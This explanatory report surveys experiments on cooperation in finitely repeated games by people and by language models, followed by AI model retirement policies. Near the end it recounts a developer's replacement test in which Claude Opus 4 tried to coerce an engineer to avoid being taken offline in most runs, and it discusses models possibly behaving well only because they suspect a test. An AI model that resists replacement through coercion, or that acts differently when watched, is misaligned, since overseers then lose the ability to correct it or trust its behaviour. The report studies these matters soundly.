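The new experiment had four versions, combining an easy or difficult game with a length of four or eight rounds. In both games, mutual cooperation paid each player 51 points and mutual defection paid 39. In the easy game, defecting on a cooperator paid 63 and left the cooperator with 22. In the difficult game, it paid 87 and left the cooperator with 5.

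To compare the versions, Embrey and colleagues asked how sure a player must be that the other will play a trigger strategy before doing the same is better than always defecting, if those are the only two options. In the easy eight-round game, two trigger players earn 8 × 51 = 408 points each, and someone who always defects against a trigger player earns 63 + 7 × 39 = 336. The trigger strategy therefore gains 72 points if the other player also uses it. If the other always defects, it loses 17 points, because the player earns 22 instead of 39 in round 1. The trigger strategy is the better choice if the chance that the other plays it is above 17/(72 + 17), or 19%.

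| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperated in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperated in round 1, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficult, four rounds** | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| **Difficult, eight rounds** | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| **Easy, four rounds** | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| **Easy, eight rounds** | 19% | 80% | 88% |

Embrey and colleagues tested whether people cooperate more in long games because they can't reason back through so many rounds, as many researchers had assumed. They chose payoffs so that the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game required the same confidence that the other player would cooperate. If the number of steps mattered in itself, people should have cooperated more in the eight-round game, but cooperation in round 1 did not differ significantly in either half of the session. The result suggests that longer games encourage cooperation mostly by making it more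 valuable when it succeeds, while a player still risks only one round of being defected on. However, each version had only three sessions, so the gap of 12 percentage points in the second half could hide a modest effect of length.

The same payoffs also affect how fast cooperation unravels. Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning model for each person and used it to simulate many more games than anyone could play in a laboratory. In the easy eight-round game, round 1 cooperation stayed above 80% for a long time. After 1,000 games, cooperation was still declining slowly and had fallen to 20% in round 4, 9% in round 5 and 1% in round 8. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%.

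They then simulated the people from the easy eight-round game playing the difficult one. Cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games, so the difference in speed came mainly from the payoffs, not from who was playing. In the easy game, people who defected a little too late lost few points, so they had little reason to change.

Defecting first gains a player even less when the other player can respond immediately. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let pairs switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment during a 60-second game, earning money continuously. People cooperated far more than in a comparable game of eight rounds. Someone who defects first in an eight-round game keeps the advantage for a whole round, but in the continuous game the other player can end it almost at once by defecting too.

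In a 2016 experiment by Kagel and McGee, two-person teams defected earlier than individuals did, and their cooperation unraveled faster, though it didn't disappear. The teams discussed each move, and their conversations showed them trying to defect one round before the other team without considering that the other team might have the same idea.

### Does cooperation ever disappear?

In 2017, Mao and colleagues studied long-run behavior by recruiting 94 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 consecutive weekdays. At first the workers defected earlier and earlier, as in the laboratory, but this trend had mostly stopped by the end of the first week. Embrey and colleagues, who summarize the experiment, report that about 40% of the workers were steady cooperators who never defected first, even when this cost them a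 good deal.

A calculation with the standard payoffs shows how such people could stop the slide. Suppose that 40% of players in a ten-round game are steady cooperators who play the trigger strategy, and that everyone else has learned to defect from round 8. One of these other players is thinking of defecting from round 7 instead. The player's points over the last four rounds would be:

| | Against a steady cooperator | Against someone who defects from round 8 | Average |
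|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect from round 7** | 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 | 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 | 8 |
| **Defect only in round 10** | 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14 | 3 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 8.6 |

Waiting until the last round to defect is better, because the chance of four good rounds with a steady cooperator outweighs the risk of cooperating once while the other player defects. If fewer than about one player in seven were a steady cooperator, it would always be better to defect one round earlier than the others, and defection could move back all the way to round 1.

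Embrey and colleagues found a weaker effect. Removing the most cooperative people from their simulations made unraveling only somewhat faster. Mao's experiment is better evidence about the long run because people actually played hundreds of games. However, it involved a single group of workers, and those willing to return every weekday for a month may be unusually patient.

Experiments with the centipede game also found that most people learned to stop sooner, but some never stopped at all. McKelvey and Palfrey reported in 1992 that even after ten games, fewer than 10% of players stopped at the first move, and fewer than 2% did in a longer version.

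Cooperation might also come back after it has disappeared. Lindgren and Verendel simulated a large population in which strategies spread when they score above average, and a low rate of random mutation keeps reintroducing the others. They first allowed only threshold strategies and started with a population that always cooperated. Players who defected in the last round took over first, then players who defected one round earlier, and so on until nearly everyone defected from the start. They proved that this final state is stable if mutation is rare enough.

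They then added two kinds of strategy. "Convincers" cooperate in the first two rounds whatever the other player does. "Followers" defect in round 1, but switch to cooperation if the other player cooperated. After these opening moves, both behave like threshold players. When everyone else defects, Followers defect too and score as well as the rest, so their numbers can grow by chance.

With the standard payoffs and ten rounds, a Convincer gets 8 points against a constant defector, while another constant defector would get 10. Against a Follower willing to cooperate to the end, a Convincer who defects only in round 10 gets 0 + 8 × 3 + 5 = 29 points. Once about a tenth of the population are Followers of this kind, Convincers do better than constant defectors. Cooperation spreads again, and then players who defect in the last round start to take over as before.

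These cycles continued in many of the simulated games even when mutation was very rare, though rarer mutation made the cooperative periods a smaller part of each cycle. The cycles occurred for a wider range of payoffs in longer games, but the population settled on defection if the payoff for mutual defection or the temptation to defect was high enough.

Nobody has seen a full cycle of this kind in the laboratory, where sessions are too short, but people sometimes play like Followers. Embrey and colleagues estimate that in the first difficult eight-round game, a version of tit-for-tat that defects in round 1 was common. By the last game, constant defection was the most common single strategy.

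### The last round and the first

The data collected by Embrey and colleagues include two more experiments with ten-round games. Bereby-Meyer and Roth had 74 people play 20 games in 2006, and Cooper and colleagues had 30 people play only two in 1996. These are the percentages who cooperated in the final game of each experiment, with ranges where the experimenters used several sets of payoffs:

| Experiment | Rounds per game | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in the last round |
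|---|---|---|---|
| **Dal Bó** | 4 | 32–34 | 8–12 |
| **Friedman and Oprea** | 8 | 63–87 | 3–23 |
| **Andreoni and Miller** | 10 | 86 | 0 |
| **Bereby-Meyer and Roth** | 10 | 93 | 7 |
| **Cooper and colleagues** | 10 | 67 | 27 |
| **Embrey and colleagues, difficult** | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| **Embrey and colleagues, easy** | 4 | 45 | 0 |
| **Embrey and colleagues, difficult** | 8 | 58 | 3 |
| **Embrey and colleagues, easy** | 8 | 88 | 9 |

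In all but two cases, at most 12% of people cooperated in the last round. The exceptions were Friedman and Oprea's mildest set of payoffs, with 23%, and the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, with 27%, where the temptation to defect was weaker still and people had hardly any practice. People might stop cooperating in the last round because they expect less of each other, or because their choice can no longer affect later rounds. Two experiments designed to separate these motives, by Reuben and Suetens and by Cabral and colleagues, found that people had cooperated mainly for the sake of later rounds.

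In every experiment with eight or ten rounds, more than half of participants still cooperated in the first round. Play came closest to constant defection in the difficult four-round game, where a player facing a trigger strategy earned 204 points either by cooperating throughout or by defecting from the start.

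## Language models in games with a known last round, 2023–2026

People who know which round is last mostly stop cooperating in that round, and with practice they start to defect a little sooner. Language models vary much more. In a ten-round game, some cooperate throughout, some defect only in round 10, and some hardly cooperate at all.

In these experiments, a program sends the model a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and the results so far, and the model replies with its move. Before each new round, the program resends the whole text with the latest result added. The prompt is therefore the model's only source of information about when the game will end, and a small change in its wording can change which game the model is playing.

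### Ten rounds or at least ten

Akata and colleagues ran some of the first experiments of this kind, pairing GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models from 2023 or earlier in ten-round games. As Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) recount in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, GPT-4 played the prisoner's dilemma much like a trigger strategy. It began by cooperating but never cooperated again after a single defection, unless it was told in the prompt that the other player could make mistakes. When it was told that the game had even a very small chance of ending after each round, GPT-4 defected in every round. There is no theoretical reason for such a sharp change, because cooperation is still well worth maintaining when the chance of ending is small.

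Pal and colleagues then directly tested the effect of a known last round. Their five models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. Each played one game against every other model and one against a copy of itself, with the standard payoffs. In one version the prompt stated that the interaction "lasts 10 rounds", and in the other that it "lasts at least 10 rounds". The second wording gives only a minimum length, so there is no known last round from which to reason backward.

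When the stated length was "at least 10" rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it was exactly 10, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game it played and no other model defected, so 294 of the 300 moves were cooperative. In each game against another model, GPT-5 earned 32 points and its opponent earned 27. When GPT-5 played a copy of itself, both defected in round 10 and earned 28 points each, 2 fewer than if they had cooperated to the end.

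The four models that cooperated in round 10 would have scored more by defecting, whatever their opponent did. GPT-5 took only the first step of the backward argument. It defected in round 10 but cooperated with its own copy in round 9, even though it had good reason to expect the copy to defect in the next round.

These results come from one game per pair. Pal and colleagues used settings that make a model's answers nearly the same each time, so repeating the same prompt would probably give similar results, but a slightly different prompt might not. They asked for a single letter with no explanation. GPT-5 was the only model they set to a high level of reasoning before answering, which may be why it was the only one to take the last round into account.

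### Twenty-five models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a much larger study, found several kinds of endgame behavior. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, which the models played in 7,668 sequences of ten rounds. The prompt gave the total number of rounds at the start and the current round number each time, as in "round 7 of 10", and the models could write out their reasons before choosing.

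These are the percentages that cooperated in selected rounds, for the nine models with published round-by-round figures:

| Model | Sequences | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 72 | 100 | 71 | 56 | 57 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 71 | 100 | 69 | 65 | 56 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 90 | 100 | 69 | 59 | 59 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 87 | 100 | 67 | 61 | 32 |
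| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 61 | 87 | 67 | 54 | 0 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 56 | 63 | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 68 | 90 | 66 | 47 | 1 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 616 | 13 | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 378 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Affonso describes three types of player. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are "terminal cooperators", which cooperated more than half the time in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro is a "strategic exploiter", which cooperated in at least 54% of sequences in every round through round 9 and in none in round 10. GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap model, is an "unconditional defector", which cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

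Some models don't fit these types neatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round 10 as in round 9, so it falls between the other Claude models and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in fewer than half of their sequences in round 9, so they don't meet the definition of a strategic exploiter, but they also almost completely stopped cooperating in round 10. Affonso puts people's usual cooperation rate in the last round at 10% to 20%.

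Despite the large total, there is also little evidence about the strongest models. The nine models Affonso classes as frontier account for only 675 of the 7,668 sequences. They played each game once against each opponent, while the other 16 models played five times.

The prediction of zero cooperation also doesn't fit all ten games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games, in which each player does best by contributing nothing. But in the commons game, players draw on a shared resource and all get nothing if they take more than 70 units between them. If two players take 35 each, neither can gain by taking more or less, so an equal split is an equilibrium even in the last round. In another game, going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of the players go, so neither going nor staying away is always best. The final rate of 57% pools these games,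 which makes it hard to compare with a theory of the prisoner's dilemma.

### What the opponents were doing

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round but in only 57% of last rounds. Its opponents may account for most of this drop, although it resembles a gradual endgame effect. The frontier models never played each other, only simple programs with fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, the trigger strategy, constant cooperation, constant defection and random choice.

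In the prisoner's dilemma, three of the 13 programs always defect in round 1, and the random one does so half the time. If the other nine cooperate in round 1, a model that starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent would see its cooperation rate fall from 100% in round 1 to about 73% in round 2. Opus 4.6's rate fell to 71%.

Its later moves fit the same account. Over all ten games, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after an opponent had defected. With those rates in round 10, it would cooperate 57% of the time if its opponents had cooperated 59% of the time in round 9. That 59% is plausible, because opponents cooperated in 72% of the first nine rounds overall and retaliation tends to build up as a game goes on. Opus 4.6 may therefore have been about as willing to cooperate with a cooperative partner in round 10 as in round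 2.

The change from round 9 to round 10 measures an endgame effect better than the change since round 1 does. By that measure, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 show no endgame effect, while Opus 4.5 fell by only 8 points and Sonnet 4.5 fell by 29.

Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round of all 61 sequences, even when its opponent had cooperated until then, so retaliation can't explain its behavior. Affonso compares this with the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player cooperates until near the end to protect its reputation.

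Gemini 3 Pro may have defected only in the last round because that earns the most against tit-for-tat or a trigger strategy, which is a simpler explanation than reputation management. Over ten rounds with the standard payoffs, a player facing either strategy earns 30 points by always cooperating, 32 by defecting only in round 10, and 30 by defecting in rounds 9 and 10.

Using fixed programs as opponents also limits what the games can show about unraveling. A fixed program doesn't move its defection earlier to pre-empt a model, so the model has no reason to defect earlier in response. Gemini 3 Flash also played against other language models, and its cooperation again fell sharply in the last round. But players in a single ten-round game can't learn from earlier games, whereas the students in Selten and Stoecker's experiment learned over many games.

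### Why the two studies disagree

Claude models cooperated in every last round in Pal and colleagues' study, but in only a third to three-fifths of last rounds in the other. Much of that gap may come from the opponents. Nobody in Pal and colleagues' games defected before round 10, so a model that copies its partner had no defection to retaliate against.

The results for Google's and OpenAI's models are harder to reconcile. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in round 10, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro always defected. GPT-4o cooperated in round 10, while GPT-4.1 did so in one of 68 sequences. Both the models and the prompts differed. Affonso's prompt repeated the total number of rounds next to the current round number and left room for reasoning. Someone who reads "round 10 of 10" and then has to explain a choice is more likely to notice that it is the last round.

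Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in both studies, cooperated in every round in Pal and colleagues' study but about 20% of the time in Affonso's. In Affonso's study, it cooperated slightly more often after an opponent had defected than after one had cooperated, which matches no sensible strategy.

Differences in how the prompts labeled and ordered the options may have contributed. Pal and colleagues always listed cooperation first, as L, and defection second, as R. Affonso drew the letters at random and shuffled the order every round. A bias toward the first option would raise cooperation only in Pal and colleagues' design, although it can't explain a rate as low as 20%. Affonso also used a setting that makes answers more random, and pooled ten games, while Pal and colleagues used one.

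Other evidence also suggests that the prompt's wording matters. Pal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Huynh and colleagues told four models they would play exactly ten rounds. The strategies the models seemed to follow depended strongly on whether the prompt was in English or Vietnamese.

Results for one generation of models also do not reliably predict results for the next. Across Affonso's cooperation games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 57% with Gemini 3. An operator who replaced a model with its successor could greatly change how often an agent cooperates, even with everything else held constant.

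### Changing the chance of another round

Models that take future rounds into account should cooperate less when another round becomes less likely. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, tested this in tournaments where a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. The prompt included this probability and an instruction to maximize total score. Each tournament started with two copies of each of ten fixed strategies and two models, and those that scored well gained copies in later phases.

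The conditions of 10% and 25% meet the threshold for cooperation between trigger players, a 1/2 chance of another round, and the 75% condition does not. The table shows what a player would expect to earn against a trigger strategy, leaving aside a cap of 30 rounds that few matches reached, and how often the two models cooperated in the tournaments:

| Chance of ending after each round | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
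|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| **25%** | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| **75%** | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini followed the theory closely. In the harshest tournament, it grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini disappeared by the third phase. The two models' average scores there were nearly equal, at 2.21 and 2.17 points a move, but the selection rule magnified small differences. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

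They describe GPT-4o mini as having done the exact opposite of Gemini, because it cooperated more as the expected number of remaining rounds fell. That probably overstates the change. Matches in the 75% condition lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so most moves were opening moves and GPT-4o mini had few chances to retaliate. A model that nearly always opens with cooperation and sometimes punishes later would show the same rise even if the horizon had no effect on its choices, though it would still be failing to respond to the stronger reason to defect in shorter matches.

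The models wrote almost 32,000 explanations for their moves and often mentioned how long the game might last, but a model can mention the horizon and still misjudge it. In a match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini defected against a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, writing, "I should prioritize maximizing my points in the short term." In such a match, if an ordinary tit-for-tat player is about to defect, returning to cooperation would bring 0 points now and an average of 9 later, while constant defection would bring an average of 4 in total.

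Pal and colleagues also varied the chance of the game ending, from 1% to 50%. Cooperation can be an equilibrium at all these values, though only just at 50%. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in round 1 and after each possible result of a round, rather than playing out whole games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama opened with cooperation every time, whatever the chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 98% of trials when the chance was 1%, and in fewer than half when it was 50%. GPT-5 almost always opened with cooperation, but became less willing to restore it once both players had defected. Simply mentioning a possible end had made GPT-4 defect throughout, but it didn't have that effect on GPT-4o.

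### Noticing the kind of game but not the last round

A model can respond to whether a game has a fixed or open end without keeping track of where it is in the game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found this in Qwen 2.5, a family of freely available models with half a billion to 32 billion parameters.

The models played a ten-round, four-player public goods game. Each round, a player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pot, which returned 0.4 tokens to every player for each token in it. A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens on balance, and the group receives 1.6 in total. A selfish player contributes nothing in any round if the end is known. In the human experiment that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Average contributions by Qwen models of every size rose slightly over the game.

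Teo then compared games with a known end to games with a stated chance of continuing. The instruction-tuned version of the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had a chance of continuing, while smaller models contributed about the same in both cases. But when the prompt made the last round explicit, the largest model still contributed its usual amount, with one exception that Teo treats as noise.

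Teo concludes that the model recalls a level of cooperation that suits the type of game rather than working out what each round calls for. When the prompt gave the other players' average contribution, though, the largest model matched it about as closely as people do. The evidence comes from one family of fairly small models, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro plainly do react to the last round. Even so, it is a reason not to treat any effect of a finite horizon as proof of backward induction.

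Cooperation can also fade gradually if players have more than two choices. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play a game in which firms choose how much to produce, and the profit per unit falls as total output rises. Suppose there are two firms, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus their total output. If both produce 3 units, they earn 18 each. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both produce 4 units and earn 16 each.

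Yao and colleagues used the agents' written reasoning to build a model in which each agent values its own profit and, to some degree, the other's. The weight on the other's profit is proportional to the number of rounds remaining. In a ten-round game where the agents can see each other's moves and neither has defected, that weight is 0.9 in round 2, 0.5 in round 6 and 0.1 in round 10. With the profits above, output would rise from 3.1 units in round 2 to 3.4 in round 6 and 3.9 in round 10.

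This behavior falls between full cooperation and the equilibrium of the finite game, in which both firms would produce 4 units from the start. The agents seem to treat a shorter future as a reason to cooperate somewhat less, which would be sensible if they thought the other side might do the same. But the steady decline is built into the formula that Yao and colleagues chose to summarize the agents' reasoning. The prompts also affected behavior. Agents told to think only about the current round moved toward the one-round equilibrium, and agents with no information about the number of rounds behaved erratically. In a related game about bidding for a shared resource, the prompt explained the benefits of low bids and recommended punishing anyone who exploited them, so the agents cooperated partly because they were following advice.

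### When the players can't see the end

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own work, in which they had overlooked that the players didn't know which round was last. Their study included a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which models could send each other promises. The first release described a game of 7 to 15 rounds, with the exact length hidden from the players but the maximum known to them, and compared the models' cooperation with the constant defection that backward induction predicts.

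A check of the implementation found that every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds. The prompt displayed the current round number but did not mention when the game would end or the maximum number of rounds. Models cooperated in 89% to 95% of valid responses, right through round 15.

The difference between the described game and the real one changes what theory predicts. If the models had known the maximum number of rounds, they could have reasoned back from the last round to defection. Without a known maximum, cooperation is consistent with equilibrium as long as the players think another round is likely enough, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the comparison.

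Their audit also found that a limit on reply length had caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. A model that reasons at length could then appear to follow a rigid strategy only because it had reached the limit.

Suppose AI agents run competing vending machines for a simulated year, agree not to undercut each other, and break the truce within days. This isn't an endgame effect, because the end is still months away and the agents have ample time to retaliate. Complete unraveling could explain such an early breakdown, but so could a lack of trust. To connect the breakdown with the end date, an experimenter would have to run the same simulation without a known end and see whether the truce lasted longer.

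### Three explanations for late cooperation

A model may cooperate in a known last round for any of three reasons. It may not have worked out that the last round is different from the earlier ones. It may have worked this out and prefer to cooperate anyway. Or it may suspect that it is being tested and choose what it thinks a well-behaved model should choose.

Theorists would call the first explanation a lack of backward induction, although the last round requires only the starting point of that argument. A one-round game helps to separate it from a general preference for cooperating. Pal and colleagues gave each model the same payoffs in a single round, with a statement that there would be no further interaction, and asked 50 times:

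| Model | Cooperated in a one-round game | Cooperated in round 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0 of 50 | Always |
| **GPT-4o** | 0 of 50 | Always |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 8 of 50 | Always |
| **GPT-5** | 0 of 50 | Never |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 50 of 50 | Always |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o don't always cooperate when they can. Both defected when the prompt described a single round, even without writing out any reasoning. They cooperated in round 10 of the longer game either because they didn't treat it as a single round or because they were reciprocating nine rounds of cooperation. Adding the sentence about no further interaction to round 10 would help distinguish these explanations. If the models then defected, they had probably failed to account for the game ending. If they still cooperated, the shared history would be the more likely reason.

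For Llama, a preference for cooperating and a failure to see the gain from defecting both remain possible.

The best evidence for a preference for cooperation comes from the newer Claude models. They could write out their reasons and their prompts showed which round was last, yet Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated as often in round 10 as in round 9. They kept citing fairness and mutual benefit in their explanations, even in the last round. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training has led these models to value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction to such choices.

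An instruction may also override a preference of this kind. In a game of "several rounds", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always opened with cooperation. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points," none of the three opened with cooperation in 50 trials, while GPT-5 and Llama still did so every time. GPT-5's result fits strategic play, since a player who wants points should cooperate early and defect at the end. The results for the other three suggest that their late cooperation depends partly on how they interpret their task. If a company tells its agent to maximize profit, the agent may cooperate less than its behavior under a neutral prompt would suggest.

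The hardest explanation to rule out is that the models recognized they were being tested. Neither Pal and colleagues nor Affonso used the words "cooperate" or "defect" in their instructions, but payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the most familiar in the subject, and a model has probably seen them many times in training. The same doubt applies to tests that threaten a model with replacement.

A model that recognizes the game might cooperate to make a good impression, or it might give the textbook answer and defect in round 10, as Gemini 3 Pro did in every sequence. Affonso had planned versions with cover stories that would disguise the same incentives as a different situation, but didn't run them on a large scale. A more convincing test would hide the dilemma inside ordinary work, with a deadline after which the two agents would never deal with each other again.

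## How AI models are retired and how they respond to replacement, 2023–2026

Outside experiments, an AI model's closest equivalent to a known last round is the date its developer stops running it. Developers announce these dates because customers build software on their models and need time to switch. OpenAI's developer forum has had a category for such announcements since July 2023. Anthropic's public record of them goes back to September 2024, when the company gave about two months' notice for the first Claude models.

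A developer deprecates a model by announcing that it will withdraw the model, usually on a stated date. The model keeps working until the developer retires it, and the time between the announcement and the retirement is the notice period.

### Anthropic's dates

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises not to retire each active model before a certain day, usually a year after release, but sets no actual retirement date. Before retiring a publicly released model, it gives at least 60 days' notice, emails customers who use the model, and recommends a replacement.

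Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and promised to keep it available until at least November 24, 2026. On November 23, 2026, it announced that the model would retire on January 22, 2027, 60 days after the notice. Before then, Anthropic had given only an earliest possible retirement date.

Two older models followed a similar course. The earliest dates in this table come from an earlier version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations*:

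| Model | Earliest date promised | Notice | Retirement | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4** | May 14, 2026 | April 14, 2026 | June 15, 2026 | 62 |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | August 5, 2026 | June 5, 2026 | August 5, 2026 | 61 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | November 24, 2026 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 60 |

All three retirements fell within two months of the earliest date, so anyone who knew that date could have made a good guess at the real one long before the notice.

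Notice periods used to vary more. Claude Opus 3 had 189 days' notice in 2025, but the six notices issued since December 2025 were all for 60 to 62 days, close to the promised minimum.

It also protects models that are past their earliest retirement date. Anthropic could have retired Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 15, 2026, but had given no notice by December 3, so the model can't retire before February 2027. Each additional day without notice delays the earliest possible retirement by a day. By contrast, Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on June 9, 2026, without setting a retirement date, so its users know that it will be retired but not when.

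### OpenAI's dates

OpenAI promises different minimum notice periods for different kinds of model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster withdrawal:

| Kind of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| **Generally available** | 6 months |
| **Specialized versions and image generators** | 3 months |
| **Previews** | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks |

These are minimums. A preview model for cybersecurity, for instance, got 88 days in November 2026. OpenAI also publishes the dates in a form software can read. When a program requests the list of available models, a model's entry may include a "shutdown_date" field.

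On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the small versions of both from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, on January 14, 2027. These look like generally available models, unlike OpenAI's examples of specialized ones, which are versions for chat, coding or research. If so, the policy called for six months' notice, and GPT-4o should have remained available until at least April 14, 2027. OpenAI gave the full six months for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

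OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period in its schedule. It may count these older models as specialized, or it may have relied on the exception for safety and compliance. At least one customer on the developer forum described the shutdown as "without required notice". A minimum notice period is therefore weaker evidence about a model's future than a rule of a repeated game would be.

These schedules will also prevent researchers from repeating Pal and colleagues' cooperation games on the same models through the standard interfaces. Of the five models in those games, Claude Sonnet 4 was retired in June 2026, GPT-5 is due to be retired on December 11, and GPT-4o is due to follow in January.

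### One model, several end dates

Two agents that run on the same model can have different end dates, because a developer's retirement date doesn't bind every cloud company that offers the model. In November 2026, *Claude Opus 4.5* in the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock service still showed no end date for the model. AWS promises at least six months' notice before it removes a model, so Opus 4.5 should stay on Bedrock until at least May 2027, more than three months after Anthropic's retirement date.

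GPT-4o has had even more retirement dates. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it because some paying users wanted more time to adjust. On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT again, this time with 15 days' notice. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* let business and education customers keep GPT-4o for a while in assistants they had customized. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's cloud had two more dates, depending on how a customer had set up the model.

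| Where GPT-4o ran | Last day |
|---|---|
| **ChatGPT, for most users** | February 13, 2026 |
| **Microsoft's cloud, standard setup** | March 31, 2026 |
| **Customized assistants of business and education customers** | April 3, 2026 |
| **Microsoft's cloud, other setups** | October 1, 2026 |
| **OpenAI's API** | January 14, 2027 |

Even the last of these dates may not be final, because OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown. AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models that reached Bedrock from September 2026 on, also allows for private arrangements between a customer and a model's developer. Once AWS has given notice, a customer who doesn't use the model for 15 days may lose access early.

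An agent can also outlast the model it runs on. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it automatically moved users' customized assistants to newer models. Each assistant keeps its name and instructions, so anyone dealing with it may not notice that the model has changed.

### Whether a model knows its own date

A model's training data usually doesn't include its retirement date, because training ends long before the developer sets the date. According to AWS, Opus 4.5 has a knowledge cutoff of March 2025, 20 months before Anthropic gave notice of the model's retirement. An agent running on Opus 4.5 can get the retirement date only if its operator puts it in the prompt or the agent looks it up.

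To look up its retirement date, an agent needs web access and must know which model it runs on and which company hosts it. Otherwise, it may find a date that doesn't apply. The agent then retains the information only while it stays in the prompt or in notes that the agent's software reloads later. Two agents that interact every day may differ in all these respects, even when the retirement notice is public.

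Retirement notices aren't always fully public. According to a thread on OpenAI's forum, customers received an email about the shutdown of some speech models before the models appeared on OpenAI's public list of shutdowns. The list now includes them.

### The replacement test of 2025

Developers have tested what models do when they learn they will be replaced. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

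Opus 4 tried to coerce the engineer responsible for the replacement in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models also tried coercion, but less often.

Anthropic designed the scenario so that Opus 4 could only coerce the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred legitimate ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic found this kind of coercion hard to provoke and saw no sign that it affected the model's ordinary work.

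This test, like the later ones on replacement, provides little evidence about cooperation before a fixed end. Players in a finitely repeated game can't add a round, but the model in this test could hope to prevent its replacement, and Anthropic measured whether it tried. A model that resists replacement might still help a partner until a date it can't change, while one that accepts replacement without protest might stop returning favors the day before.

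### Preserved weights, interviews and Claude Opus 3

Anthropic responded partly by changing how it retires models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) argued that models may behave better if developers make retirement less troubling for them. It also raised the more speculative possibility that models have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model again. Anthropic still retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number, but it hopes to make past models available to the public again.

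Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to make the interviews standard and to give more support to users who had grown attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure for the interviews and published a page of advice for those users.

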